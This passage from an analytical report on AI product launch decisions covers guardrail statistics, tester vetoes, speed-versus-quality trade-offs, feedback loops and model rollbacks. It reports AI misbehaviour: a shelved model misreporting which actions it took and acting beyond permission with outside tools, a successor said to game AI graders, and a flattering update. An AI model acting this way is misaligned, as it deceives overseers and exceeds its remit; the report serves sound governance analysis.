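| 20,000 | 82.0% | 81.4% | −0.6 (−1.4 to +0.2) | Pass |
| 20,000 | 82.0% | 79.0% | −3.0 (−3.8 to −2.2) | Reject |

The first sample doesn't rule out a loss of almost 4 points, twice what the company had said it would accept. Many teams would still have launched, because the main metric is clearly up and the interval includes zero, so an ordinary significance test detects no decline. But a team can pass an ordinary test just by collecting too little data, whereas passing a non-inferiority test requires evidence that any harm is small.

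The company could have worked out in advance that 2,000 conversations were too few. Even if the update had no effect on corrections, it would have had only a 38% chance of passing. If the old version's rate is *p*, an 80% chance requires roughly

n = 2p(1 − p)(1.96 + 0.84)² / m²

conversations per group. With p = 0.82 and m = 0.02, that is about 5,800. Halving the margin would quadruple it.

Having many guardrails makes it harder for a good update to pass. If a harmless update has an 80% chance of passing each of five independent guardrails, it has only a 33% chance of passing all five. Raising each chance to 95% raises the combined chance to 77%, so a few guardrails with plenty of data are better than many with little. The team should also fix the number of samples beforehand. An update whose true loss is exactly 2 points has a 2.5% chance of passing each time, so a team that keeps sampling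 until it gets a pass will eventually get one.

### Whether testers should have a veto

The main reason to let testers stop a launch is that guardrails can't cover a problem nobody has thought to measure. The obvious objection is that testers' impressions are arbitrary. OpenAI's testers are experienced model designers, not typical users, and it acknowledges that their work involves "judgment and taste". People also remember the HH case because the testers were right, but OpenAI has not published how often testers dislike updates that turn out to be fine.

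Suppose that 10 out of 100 updates are seriously flawed, and that testers object to 80% of the flawed ones and 20% of the sound ones. They will object to 8 flawed updates and 18 sound ones, so more than two-thirds of their objections will be false alarms. If every objection blocked an update, the company would lose 18 sound updates to avoid 8 flawed ones, which might not be worthwhile.

But a veto can be temporary. If it only delays the launch until someone has investigated the complaint, the false alarms cause 18 delays. The first step is to check whether the testers can reliably tell the difference. The company can show 12 testers unlabelled sets of answers from the old and new versions and ask each of them which set flatters more. If they were all guessing, ten or more would pick the new version only about 2% of the time.

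The next step is to test the complaint. When a user mockingly asked HH about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", it answered that the idea had potential. A tester who thought the model was too complimentary could have written 100 equally bad business plans in a day or two and counted how many the old and new versions each praised. Unlike the blind comparison, this would also show whether the difference was large enough to matter.

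User ratings are impressions too. They come from far more people, so they represent users better, but most reflect a quick reaction to one answer, whereas testers spend hours with a model. When a metric is also part of the reward signal, as it was for HH, a rise in it is a weak reason to dismiss testers who disagree.

Someone senior still needs the power to overrule a veto, or one stubborn tester could block every launch. That person should have to explain each overruling in writing. If the company later checks who was right, it will learn how much weight to give its testers' impressions.

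### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, and problems with reliability or personality as formal reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only imperfect measurements or testers' impressions and A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

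These promises address most of the failures, but they don't specify who can block a launch. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which covers severe risks such as help with biological weapons, is more explicit. A group of internal leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards but has no veto, because senior leadership can approve or reject its recommendations. A board committee oversees the decisions.

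GPT-5, which became the default model in August 2025, validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. This suggests OpenAI was willing to release a less flattering model, though some users found it cold. In October, Nick Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition and set the goal of increasing daily users.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its behaviour. In the Wall Street Journal report *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) describes this as rare for a major developer. The model was due to appear in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in October. It was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help.

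Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had and hadn't taken. It was also more prone to continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe, Jain said. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision on 28 September.

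This is good evidence that behaviour can now block a release at OpenAI. In April 2025, the company used its deception tests mainly to track progress. Seventeen months later, deception was part of the reason it did not release a more capable model. The decision was also costly. Jackson (2026) notes in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that it came a day before OpenAI's developer conference, when some users were promising to switch to Anthropic's models. He rejects the claim that the announcement was just a way to attract attention, partly because investors had been reacting badly to news about safety.

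It is weaker evidence that OpenAI would now make a different decision about a model like HH. GPT-6.1 Astra failed tests that measured the problem, so OpenAI didn't have to choose between good metrics and uneasy testers. Its faults could also have caused damage outside the company, and there had already been a summer of reports about AI agents going out of control. Flattery is easier to excuse, especially if it brings users back. When a company overrules its testers and nothing visibly goes wrong, outsiders may never hear about it.

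According to Jackson, OpenAI planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model while working on the faults. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the next release, came out on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the problem persisted. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), he calls GPT-6.2 Astra "pretty misaligned" and says that it often goes beyond what users wanted and is very good at producing what an AI grader will reward. He also quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI has more work to do on making its models "nice to work with". Mowshowitz's verdict is an impression too, so it is a reason to test for those faults but doesn't establish that OpenAI should have held the model back.

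## Trading answer quality for speed

It is hard to weigh a tester's feeling that a model is slightly off against a number, especially latency, the time a user waits for a response. Servers record latency to the millisecond, so a team can see almost at once whether a change has reduced it. Making an assistant faster often saves money too, because generating less text takes less computing. There is also good experimental evidence that people use a faster product more.

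### The delay experiments at Google and Bing

Google deliberately slowed search results for some users and compared them with a control group. *Speed Matters for Google Web Search* (Brutlag, 2009) reports the effect on daily searches per user.

| Added delay | Point in the page load | Length of test | Change in searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | Before the page header | 4 weeks | None reported |
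| 100 ms | Before the page header | 4 weeks | −0.20% |
| 200 ms | After the page header | 6 weeks | −0.29% |
| 200 ms | After the ads | 4 weeks | −0.30% |
| 400 ms | After the page header | 6 weeks | −0.59% |

The effect grew over time. Users with the 400 ms delay made 0.44% fewer searches in the first three weeks and 0.74% fewer in the next three. They were still making 0.21% fewer over the five weeks after Google removed the delay.

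Bing tested longer delays and found that two extra seconds reduced searches per user by 1.8% and revenue per user by 4.3%, according to *Do Small Changes in Performance Really Matter?* (2009), a report on the conference where both companies presented their results. DBTA's *Experiments in Web Search Performance* adds that a one-second delay made users almost two seconds slower to respond, perhaps because their attention had wandered.

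People often cite these figures alongside a larger one from a Google test. Users had told Google they wanted more results per page, but when it showed 30 instead of 10, traffic and revenue in the test group fell by 20%. According to *Speed Still Matters*, Google's Marissa Mayer blamed the loading time, which had risen from 0.4 to 0.9 seconds. But the test also changed the page itself, and in the controlled experiment a 0.4-second delay reduced searches by only about 0.6%, so the longer wait probably explains only a small part of the 20% drop.

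Brutlag treats more searches as a sign of satisfaction "all other things being equal". That condition held in the delay experiments because both groups got the same results. The measure fails when quality also changes, as when Bing gave people worse results and they searched more. The experiments therefore show that people dislike waiting when it doesn't get them better results, but not that they prefer a quick bad answer to a slow good one.

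### Why reasoning models change the trade

A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers, which can take several minutes. Cutting that time usually makes the answer worse, whereas search engines could cut their delay without making their results worse.

If a user can check an answer and try again, a better measure than latency is the time to a correct result. Suppose each answer takes *t* seconds to arrive and *c* seconds to check, and is correct with probability *p*. If attempts are independent, the expected time is

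T = (t + c) / p

Take a fast model that answers in 10 seconds and is right 60% of the time, and a slow one that takes 60 seconds and is right 90% of the time. (These numbers are invented.)

| Time to check an answer | Fast model | Slow model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 33 seconds | 78 seconds |
| 90 seconds | 167 seconds | 167 seconds |
| 5 minutes | 517 seconds | 400 seconds |

A team that looked only at latency would always choose a fast model over a slower one that gives better answers. That works when the user can check the answer at a glance, but the slower model is better for code that takes five minutes to test.

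The formula doesn't apply if users can't recognise a wrong answer, because they won't try again. The slow model then takes 50 seconds longer per answer and prevents 30 errors in every 100 answers. It is worth the wait if an error loses the user more than 50/0.3 seconds, or just under three minutes. But these users notice the wait and not the errors, so their behaviour will favour the fast model even when an error would set them back a week.

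### Three changes to Claude Code

Claude Code is a programming tool in which Anthropic's Claude models read, write and run code in a developer's project. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that three changes made the tool worse in spring 2026.

| Change | Live in 2026 | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | 4 March – 7 April | Avoid waits so long that the app seemed frozen | Users found Claude less intelligent |
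| Clearing old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March – 10 April | Make it quicker to resume a session | A bug made Claude forgetful and repetitive |
| Word limits | 16 – 20 April | Make Claude less wordy | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

Anthropic lowered the default effort setting as a deliberate trade-off. In its own tests, medium effort was slightly less intelligent than high effort and much faster on most tasks. The company knew about the loss but misjudged how much it would matter to users. When people complained, Anthropic first made the setting easier to find, but most users stayed on medium. After more complaints, it restored the higher default and called the earlier decision to lower it "the wrong tradeoff".

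A software bug caused the forgetfulness. Claude normally keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation so that it can see why it made each edit. To save time and money, Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once, when someone resumed a session after more than an hour. Instead, the software cleared it again at every later turn, so Claude had less and less record of what it was doing and why. The bug also stopped the software from reusing stored text, so the update probably wasted time and money rather than saving them. Anthropic believes the lack of reuse is why some customers reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

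Anthropic chose to shorten Claude's writing but didn't know that this would harm its code. It instructed Claude to write at most 25 words between actions and at most 100 in a final response, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing found no decline. Anthropic discovered a 3% drop only when it ran a broader set of tests and removed lines from the instructions to see what each one did.

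A company can settle a trade-off between speed and quality by finding out what its users prefer, but the forgetfulness came from a bug and needed better testing. Describing all three changes as a choice of speed over quality would suggest the wrong remedy for it.

OpenAI made two similar mistakes. According to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), on 10 January it reduced the thinking time of two ChatGPT settings because users preferred faster responses. It also accidentally reduced the thinking time of the "Extended" setting, which was meant for people who wanted more thinking, and took 25 days to restore it.

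### Why the damage looked random

The bug in Claude Code affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour. It got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and the staff's own use of the product. Some staff were using a version built for testing new features, so they didn't always see what customers saw. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to reproduce, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause.

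The original tests were too narrow to detect the effect of the word limits. Small declines also take a lot of data to detect. If a model's task completion rate falls from 70% to 67%, a test needs about 3,800 attempts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Giving both versions the same tasks can reduce this number.

Anthropic says the changes together looked like "broad, inconsistent degradation" because they affected different users at different times. In early April, one developer could have had the lower effort setting, and another could have had the bug as well. A third could have avoided both by switching back to high effort and never leaving a session idle. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reported the complaints on 14 April, after Anthropic had fixed the first two problems and before it introduced the word limits.

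Averages made the pattern harder to see. Suppose a bug affects 10% of sessions and reduces the share of satisfied users in them from 90% to 70%. Overall satisfaction falls only to 88%, which could be mistaken for normal weekly variation. Comparing sessions that had been idle with those that hadn't would show the full 20-point gap, but someone would think to make that comparison only if they already suspected that idle time mattered.

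Some users doubted that speed was the real motive. Nolan describes widespread speculation that Anthropic was short of computing capacity, though the company said it does not degrade its models to cope with demand. One commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* called latency "a convenient excuse" for cutting costs. Outsiders can't easily tell which motive was the real one, since less thinking saves both time and computing. In its own account, Anthropic also lists lower token use as a benefit of medium effort.

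### The ChatGPT router

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it added a router to ChatGPT that sent each question to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman said that use of reasoning models rose from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers.

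On 11 December 2025, OpenAI removed the router for free users and for subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan. They now got the fast model, GPT-5.2 Instant, unless they chose "Thinking" from a menu. There are three explanations for the decision:

- OpenAI wrote that it wanted "to maximize choice", and told WIRED that these users preferred the standard chat experience.
- One unnamed source told WIRED that the router had reduced daily active users, because reasoning models can take minutes to answer.
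- Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* presents the change as a way to save money.

All three claims could be true. The one about daily active users is plausible, since delays much shorter than these reduced people's use of search engines. But it rests on a single source, and The Decoder gives no figure for the fall. Even a large fall wouldn't show that the slower answers were less useful to the people who waited for them.

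The router had also handled some conversations with people in distress. In September 2025, Turley wrote that OpenAI was testing a system that could switch to a more careful model for individual messages on sensitive or emotional topics (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Decoder reports that Free and Go users lost this switching in December. OpenAI replied that GPT-5.2 Instant now scored better on safety benchmarks.

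OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that an October update to the default model reduced unsatisfactory responses in such conversations by 65–80%. That is an improvement on earlier fast models, but the change is justified only if the fast model also does as well as the reasoning model that would otherwise have answered.

In September 2026, OpenAI also stopped automatically switching Plus and Pro subscribers to reasoning models, except for safety. These subscribers now set the thinking level themselves. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, free and Go users get a fast model by default and can select "Think" for harder questions.

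### Why the two companies went opposite ways

Anthropic returned to the slower setting and OpenAI to the faster one, and both said they were following their users' wishes. Their users' tasks explain part of the difference. A developer who gets faulty code may lose an afternoon but will usually notice the fault. Someone who asks ChatGPT which team has won the most Super Bowls loses little if the answer is wrong. But the same default also applies when free users ask about medicines and tenancy agreements, where a mistake can be serious and hard to spot.

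Developers can't always see errors either. One user quoted by InfoQ pointed out that a drop in quality is obvious when a person is watching, but may go unnoticed in an automated process until several tasks later.

The companies also seem to have relied on different evidence. Anthropic responded to complaints, which tend to come from committed users, while OpenAI reportedly looked at DAU, which counts all active users but doesn't measure wrong answers. People tend to keep whatever setting they are given, so if Anthropic had gone by how many changed the effort setting, it might have concluded that medium was fine. Few free users chose a reasoning model before the router existed, but that is equally weak evidence that they preferred speed, because many didn't know they had a choice.

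### How to make an assistant faster safely

A team should measure the time to a correct result separately for each kind of task. For code, this could be the time until the program passes its tests. For questions, reviewers can grade a sample of answers, and the error rate can serve as a guardrail metric for any change meant to save time.

Very long waits need a separate test because they may call for a different solution from ordinary ones. Suppose that 95 out of 100 tasks take 20 seconds and the other five take 10 minutes, for an average of 49 seconds. Halving the thinking time on every task lowers the average to about 25 seconds. Stopping the five long tasks after two minutes lowers it by about as much and leaves the other 95 untouched. But the long tasks may most need the thinking, so it would be better still to show users some progress after two minutes and let them choose whether to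 stop.

A company can also make waiting easier for users without reducing how much the model thinks. Since October 2026, GPT-6 has been able to start answering while it is still thinking and add to the answer later. OpenAI would need to check that people don't act on the first part before a correction arrives.

Letting users choose a thinking level helps those who know what they need, but most will stay on the default, so the company still has to choose a good one. It can set different defaults for different groups of users. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said in April that Anthropic would test high effort as the default for business customers, according to Nolan.

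Finally, a change that might reduce quality should have a soak period, a fixed time when only a limited group gets the change while the company looks for problems that are slow to appear. Anthropic has promised soak periods, gradual rollouts and broader tests for any change that could make Claude less intelligent. The period has to be long enough for unusual situations to occur, such as a developer returning to yesterday's session. The group should also include real customers using the public version, because the word limits passed several weeks of internal testing.

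Soak periods for different changes should not overlap unless the company can separate their effects. One way to do this is to give each change to a random half of the test group, chosen independently for each change. Comparing people with and without a change then gives its average effect, because the other changes are equally common in both groups.

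## Watching for feedback loops and undoing a change

A soak period can catch a bug, but some problems start only once everyone has the change. The system begins to learn from behaviour it caused. Users' tastes and habits shift, and people who write posts or make videos adapt to what the ranking rewards. A proxy metric that worked at launch can therefore stop working even if the team changes nothing else.

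### When a loop settles down

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes feedback loops mathematically. It calls a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data stay the same whichever model a company uses. Here each model produces its own data. If θ stands for a model's parameters, D(θ) is the distribution of data that people generate while the company uses that model. Retraining means fitting the next model to data from the current one:

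θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average loss ℓ(z; θ) over data z from D(θₜ)

A model is performatively stable if retraining on its own data gives back the same model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles on a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the most that the data can shift when the parameters move by one unit. The loss must curve upwards by at least γ everywhere, so that one model fits the data clearly better than its neighbours. β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes as the model or the data change. If ε is too large, retraining may never settle on one model.

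Suppose a video app predicts how many minutes of football a user will watch each week, and shows more football the higher the prediction. The user watches 20 minutes plus *r* minutes for every minute predicted. Each week the app retrains, so its next prediction is what the user just watched:

θₜ₊₁ = 20 + rθₜ

When the loss is squared error, γ and β are equal, so the loop settles if *r* is between −1 and 1. The table starts from a prediction of 10 minutes.

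| Week | r = 0.5 | r = 1.2 | r = −1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 25 | 32 | 8 |
| 2 | 32.5 | 58.4 | 10.4 |
| 3 | 36.3 | 90.1 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 38.1 | 128.1 | 11.0 |
| Eventually | Settles at 40 | Grows until the user runs out of time | Alternates between 0 and 20 |

In the last column, the user gets tired of football whenever the app shows a lot of it. Moving only halfway to the new estimate each week would fix this case, and the prediction would settle at about 9 minutes. The same change would slow the growth in the middle column but not stop it.

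The stable case is the easiest to overlook. At 40 minutes the prediction is exactly right, so the model passes any accuracy test, but 20 of those minutes happen only because the app predicted them. The user may or may not be glad of the extra viewing. Stability here depends only on prediction error, not on usefulness.

A team can estimate *r* by adding 10 minutes to the prediction for randomly chosen users. If those users watch 5 minutes more than everyone else, *r* is about 0.5. The estimate may not stay accurate, because the theory assumes that the same model always produces the same data, but users learn from experience. Google's users, for example, became less willing to click on any ads after seeing poor ones.

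### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

The best-documented case of producers adapting to a ranking began in January 2018, when Facebook changed its News Feed to favour "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), especially between friends and family. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for well-being than interacting with people. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook but get more out of it.

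Hagey and Horwitz (2021) report a second motive in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation based on internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

The new metric gave 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a "significant" comment, message or reshare. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz's CNN report on the same documents, states that Facebook multiplied the points by 0.5 if the two people were only members of the same group and by 0.3 if they were strangers. A stranger's angry comment could therefore earn 9 points.

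Facebook chose these weights in just over a month. It surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful, and used experiments to estimate how many new posts people write when they get more likes or comments. People cared more about who interacted with them than about the type of interaction. Many also cared little about having their posts reshared, but Facebook gave a significant reshare the maximum 30 points.

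The change worked at first by the company's own measures. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the decline in comments and mostly improved the number of daily users. Hagey and Horwitz write that time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but Metz cites a 2019 internal note saying that people spent more time looking at their feeds. In surveys in the summer of 2018, many users said the quality of their feeds had declined.

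Publishers and political parties noticed which posts the ranking favoured. In autumn 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". One of BuzzFeed's most successful posts, a list of things white people are supposedly guilty of saying, drew 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race. In April 2019, Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated its share of negative posts had risen from 50% to 80% because of the change. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

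Facebook's own analysis supported the complaints from publishers and political parties, who had reasons to blame the company. BuzzFeed, for instance, had lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of 2018. In November 2018, a Facebook researcher found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments, and that the same was true for 13 other popular publishers and sites.

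*Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (Zaman, Couto and Garimella, 2026) also provides some outside evidence. It examined posts from public pages and groups followed by about 1,100 Americans. Compared with a forecast from earlier trends, the political share of posts was 15.5% higher in the first year after the change and 22.1% higher by the fourth, while the number of political posts hardly changed. The paper attributes this to Facebook filtering out non-political posts. But the data cover what pages published, not what Facebook showed, so a better explanation may be that pages published less non-political material. Elections, the pandemic and other ranking changes in the same years make the size of the effect uncertain.

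Neither an ordinary A/B test nor a long holdout can detect this kind of adaptation, because the groups of users being compared see posts by the same publishers. A company could instead launch a ranking in a few countries first and compare what publishers produce there and elsewhere.

### What Facebook reversed

Facebook undid parts of the change over several years. In spring 2020 it gave less weight to predicted comments and shares further down a chain of reshares, but only for civic and health content, where tests had shown that this reduced false content. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed extending the fix. She wrote that Zuckerberg was open to testing it, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

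That condition made MSI a guardrail metric for changes meant to repair MSI. If a metric rewards reshares of false or divisive posts, a good repair will probably lower it, so the condition would tend to block the most needed repairs. The team needed a guardrail that didn't depend on comments and reshares, such as users' ratings of their feeds.

Facebook also cut the weight of the "angry" reaction from 5 points to 1.5, and then to zero in autumn 2020. Nieman Lab (2021), summarising a Washington Post investigation, reports that users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and were just as active as before. At least for this signal, the feared loss of engagement did not occur. Cunningham and colleagues note that in 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to rank political posts higher.

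Facebook disputed the Journal's account. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021), then the company's vice president of global affairs, denied that Facebook ignored inconvenient research and argued that some proposed fixes have worse side effects than the problem. He did not discuss the 2018 weights. A spokesman told the Journal that partisan divisions had been growing since long before Facebook existed. That is a fair response to the claim that Facebook caused those divisions, but it does not address the evidence that publishers changed their posts.

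Producers do not always adapt to a change in ranking. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz et al., 2025) tracked 40 American news organisations while Facebook's parent company, Meta, was ranking news lower. Reactions to their posts fell by 78%, but the organisations did not post less. When Meta ended the policy in January 2025, reactions rose again, especially for low-quality sources. Lifting a restriction may therefore bring back the material it had suppressed most.

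### Why competition can favour clickbait

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, use game theory to work out what producers will make if a platform ranks by engagement. They make these assumptions:

- Each creator makes one item and chooses how much quality and how much clickbait to put into it.
- Both increase engagement, but clickbait is the cheaper way to do so.
- Users benefit from quality and dislike clickbait. They can tell in advance what an item is worth to them, and skip it if that is less than zero.
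- The platform shows each user the most engaging item that they won't skip, and creators want to be shown.

In a simple version, an item with quality *q* and clickbait *g* has engagement *q* + *g* and is worth 1 + *q* − *g* to the user. If clickbait takes no effort to add, a rival can beat any item worth more than zero on engagement by offering the same quality with more clickbait. Competition continues until *g* = 1 + *q*, when every item is worth zero to the user. If the platform picked items at random, creators would have no reason to add quality or clickbait, so *q* and *g* would both be zero and each item would be worth 1.

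Immorlica and colleagues prove that users do worse under engagement ranking than under random recommendations whenever clickbait takes less effort to make than quality, all users are alike, and an item made with no effort has some value. If effortless items are worth nothing, users get no value from either method. If users differ in how much clickbait they tolerate, engagement ranking can be better than random recommendations.

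Average quality is a poor warning sign in this model. When clickbait takes no effort to produce, people see items of the same average quality as they would if the platform could rank by quality directly, but the clickbait cancels out the benefit. A team that monitored only quality would see no problem. When clickbait takes more effort, average quality falls, because creators put effort into clickbait that they could have put into quality.

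Ranking by engagement can even produce less engagement than ranking by quality if users fall into many distinct groups, because each creator then competes for a small audience and invests little. This can't happen when all users are alike.

The model also predicts that better items will contain more clickbait. In survey data on Twitter, angrier tweets had slightly more likes, with a correlation of 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed. This is weak support, partly because the test uses likes, a form of engagement, to measure quality.

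### Do recommenders make people more alike?

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 users whose tastes never changed. They measured how much pairs of similar users overlapped in what they consumed. For example, if two people have each played ten songs and five are the same, they have played 15 different songs between them and their overlap is 5 out of 15, or a third.

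When the simulated recommender was trained only once, users became slightly more alike than ideal recommendations would have made them, but the effect faded. With repeated retraining, they kept becoming more alike without getting more value from what they consumed. The users who got the least value tended to be those whose behaviour had converged most.

*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), which models online shopping, found that when people follow recommendations more often, each person buys a wider range of products but the population as a whole buys a narrower one. Whether shoppers become more alike depends on the recommender. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), which runs simulations using shopping and music data, found that each person's range shrinks over time if the share of choices that follow recommendations stays fixed. Both results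 can be true because the first paper compares different levels of use, while the second follows the same level over time.

All three studies had to assume how people respond to recommendations, so they show that homogenisation could happen but not how much occurs on real platforms. Measuring that would require randomly assigning users to a recommender that doesn't learn from its own effects and following them for months.

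### The removal and return of GPT-4o

Restoring an earlier version of a system does not undo the changes that the newer version caused. A feed model that trains on three weeks of data, as LinkedIn's does, could keep learning from the effects of a bad ranking for weeks after engineers withdrew that ranking. Publishers may have hired people to make the kind of post the ranking rewarded, and users may have come to depend on the behaviour the company wants to remove.

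OpenAI faced the last of these problems in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The new model was less flattering, and some users felt they had lost a friend, therapist or partner. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users within days. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reports that people were also angry that the router was faulty and that GPT-5 seemed little better than its predecessor, so attachment explains only part of the protest.

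The company then tried to make ChatGPT more appealing again. In October, Altman said that it had mitigated the serious mental health issues and that customers would soon be able to choose a personality such as "friendly" or "quirky". That month Turley declared his "Code Orange". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, he told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users and that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we’ve ever seen". A linked memo set the goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year.

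A goal like this can turn a correction into another feedback loop. Suppose an assistant has 100 million daily users, 4 million of whom come back only because it flatters them. Removing the flattery leaves 96 million, and a 5% increase would bring the number back to 100.8 million. The team could achieve that with better answers, but bringing back the flattery would probably be quicker. (These numbers are invented, and nobody has shown that OpenAI met its goal this way.) Before a company removes a harmful behaviour, it should estimate how much use the behaviour accounts for and lower its DAU goals by that amount.

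In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, puts this at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The percentage understates the model's popularity among those who could use it, because OpenAI had brought it back only for paying customers.

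OpenAI handled this second removal better. It gave notice, waited until few people used the model, and let users adjust the warmth and enthusiasm of newer models. Some users still protested, and others tried to build their own copies with the version OpenAI still offered to developers.

### Grief after an update

Julian De Freitas, who also led the research on how companion apps respond to a goodbye, has studied how users react to such changes. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes his team's analysis of 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two updates. These were the launch of GPT-5 and Replika's sudden removal of erotic roleplay in February 2023, after the Italian data protection authority raised concerns about children.

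| Measure | Replika | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about loss that also mentioned mental health | About 20% | About 15% |

Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". The reaction was larger among Replika users, perhaps because people use it for intimate relationships. OpenAI had also announced its update in advance, which may have softened the reaction, but two cases are too few to tell these explanations apart.

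The figures don't show how many users suffered. People who post on Reddit about a chatbot are probably more enthusiastic than most users, and the researchers looked for words such as "depressed" without assessing anyone's health. Some of the negative ChatGPT posts may have been about the router. Still, the results are a good reason to plan for users' distress when changing a chatbot's personality.

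### What to log and whom to watch

A team can't tell from click logs alone whether people wanted an item or clicked it because they saw it first. Chaney and colleagues recommend recording what the recommender was doing alongside users' behaviour. In practice, a team should log the items shown, their order and scores, and the version of the model and weights that produced them. It can also fill about 1% of positions with randomly chosen suitable items to collect some data that the ranking did not shape.

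To see whether producers are adapting, staff can grade a random sample of new posts each month, whether or not anyone has viewed them. For an assistant, they can ask every version the same set of questions and add new ones from recent conversations, since the way people use it will change.

Averages can hide harm to one group, as they did with the Claude Code bug. In April 2018, Facebook found that MSI was reducing the number of daily Android users in India, and by September it was using a different mix, with more video, in 11 countries. A team should therefore look separately at:

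- countries and types of device
- new and occasional users
- the heaviest users, who had the worst outcomes in the ChatGPT research
- people with unusual tastes, whom a recommender may serve worst
- small and large producers

### When to roll back

As with the conditions for a launch, the team should agree on triggers for a rollback in advance. The thresholds below are only examples.

| Signal | Trigger | Response |
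|---|---|---|
| Serious harm, such as an assistant encouraging self-harm | Confirmed cases that the old version would have avoided | Roll back at once |
| A guardrail metric | A loss clearly larger than the agreed margin | Roll back, then investigate |
| Daily use in one country | A clear fall of 1% while the total rises | Withdraw the change there |
| Hostility in newly written posts | A rise of 5 percentage points | Test a lower weight on comments |

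Too many triggers will produce false alarms. A team that checks 20 metrics every week at the usual 5% significance level can expect about one false alarm a week. If it acts only on results that chance would produce once in 1,000 checks, it can expect about one a year, though it will take longer to notice small harms. Serious harm should not have to meet a statistical threshold.

After a rollback or a correction, the team has to check what users see. Facebook could demote a bad post by halving its score, but according to Nieman Lab, a few posts had scores as high as a billion and stayed at the top of the feed. The team should also exclude data collected under the bad version from later training, or give it less weight.

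### How to withdraw something people depend on

If a behaviour is dangerous, a company should remove it immediately and deal with the disruption afterwards, as OpenAI did with the flattering update of April 2025. Otherwise it has time to prepare:

1. Find out who relies on the behaviour and for what, by asking heavy users as well as counting them.
2. Separate the harmful part from the rest. Users who miss a friendly tone can have one without also getting praise for bad plans.
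3. Stop offering the old version to new users, so that the number who depend on it doesn't grow.
4. Announce an end date, explain the reason, and let people try the replacement while they still have the old version.
5. Watch for distress before and after the date, and have help ready for people who mention self-harm.

A slow withdrawal is also risky, because the people most attached to a model keep using it. GPT-4o remained available for about six months after its return, although OpenAI already considered its replacement safer. A company can reduce this risk by adding safeguards to the old version during the transition. It should also keep to the end date unless it learns something new about the harm, because users have little reason to prepare if the date moves after every protest.

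## Checks from outside the company

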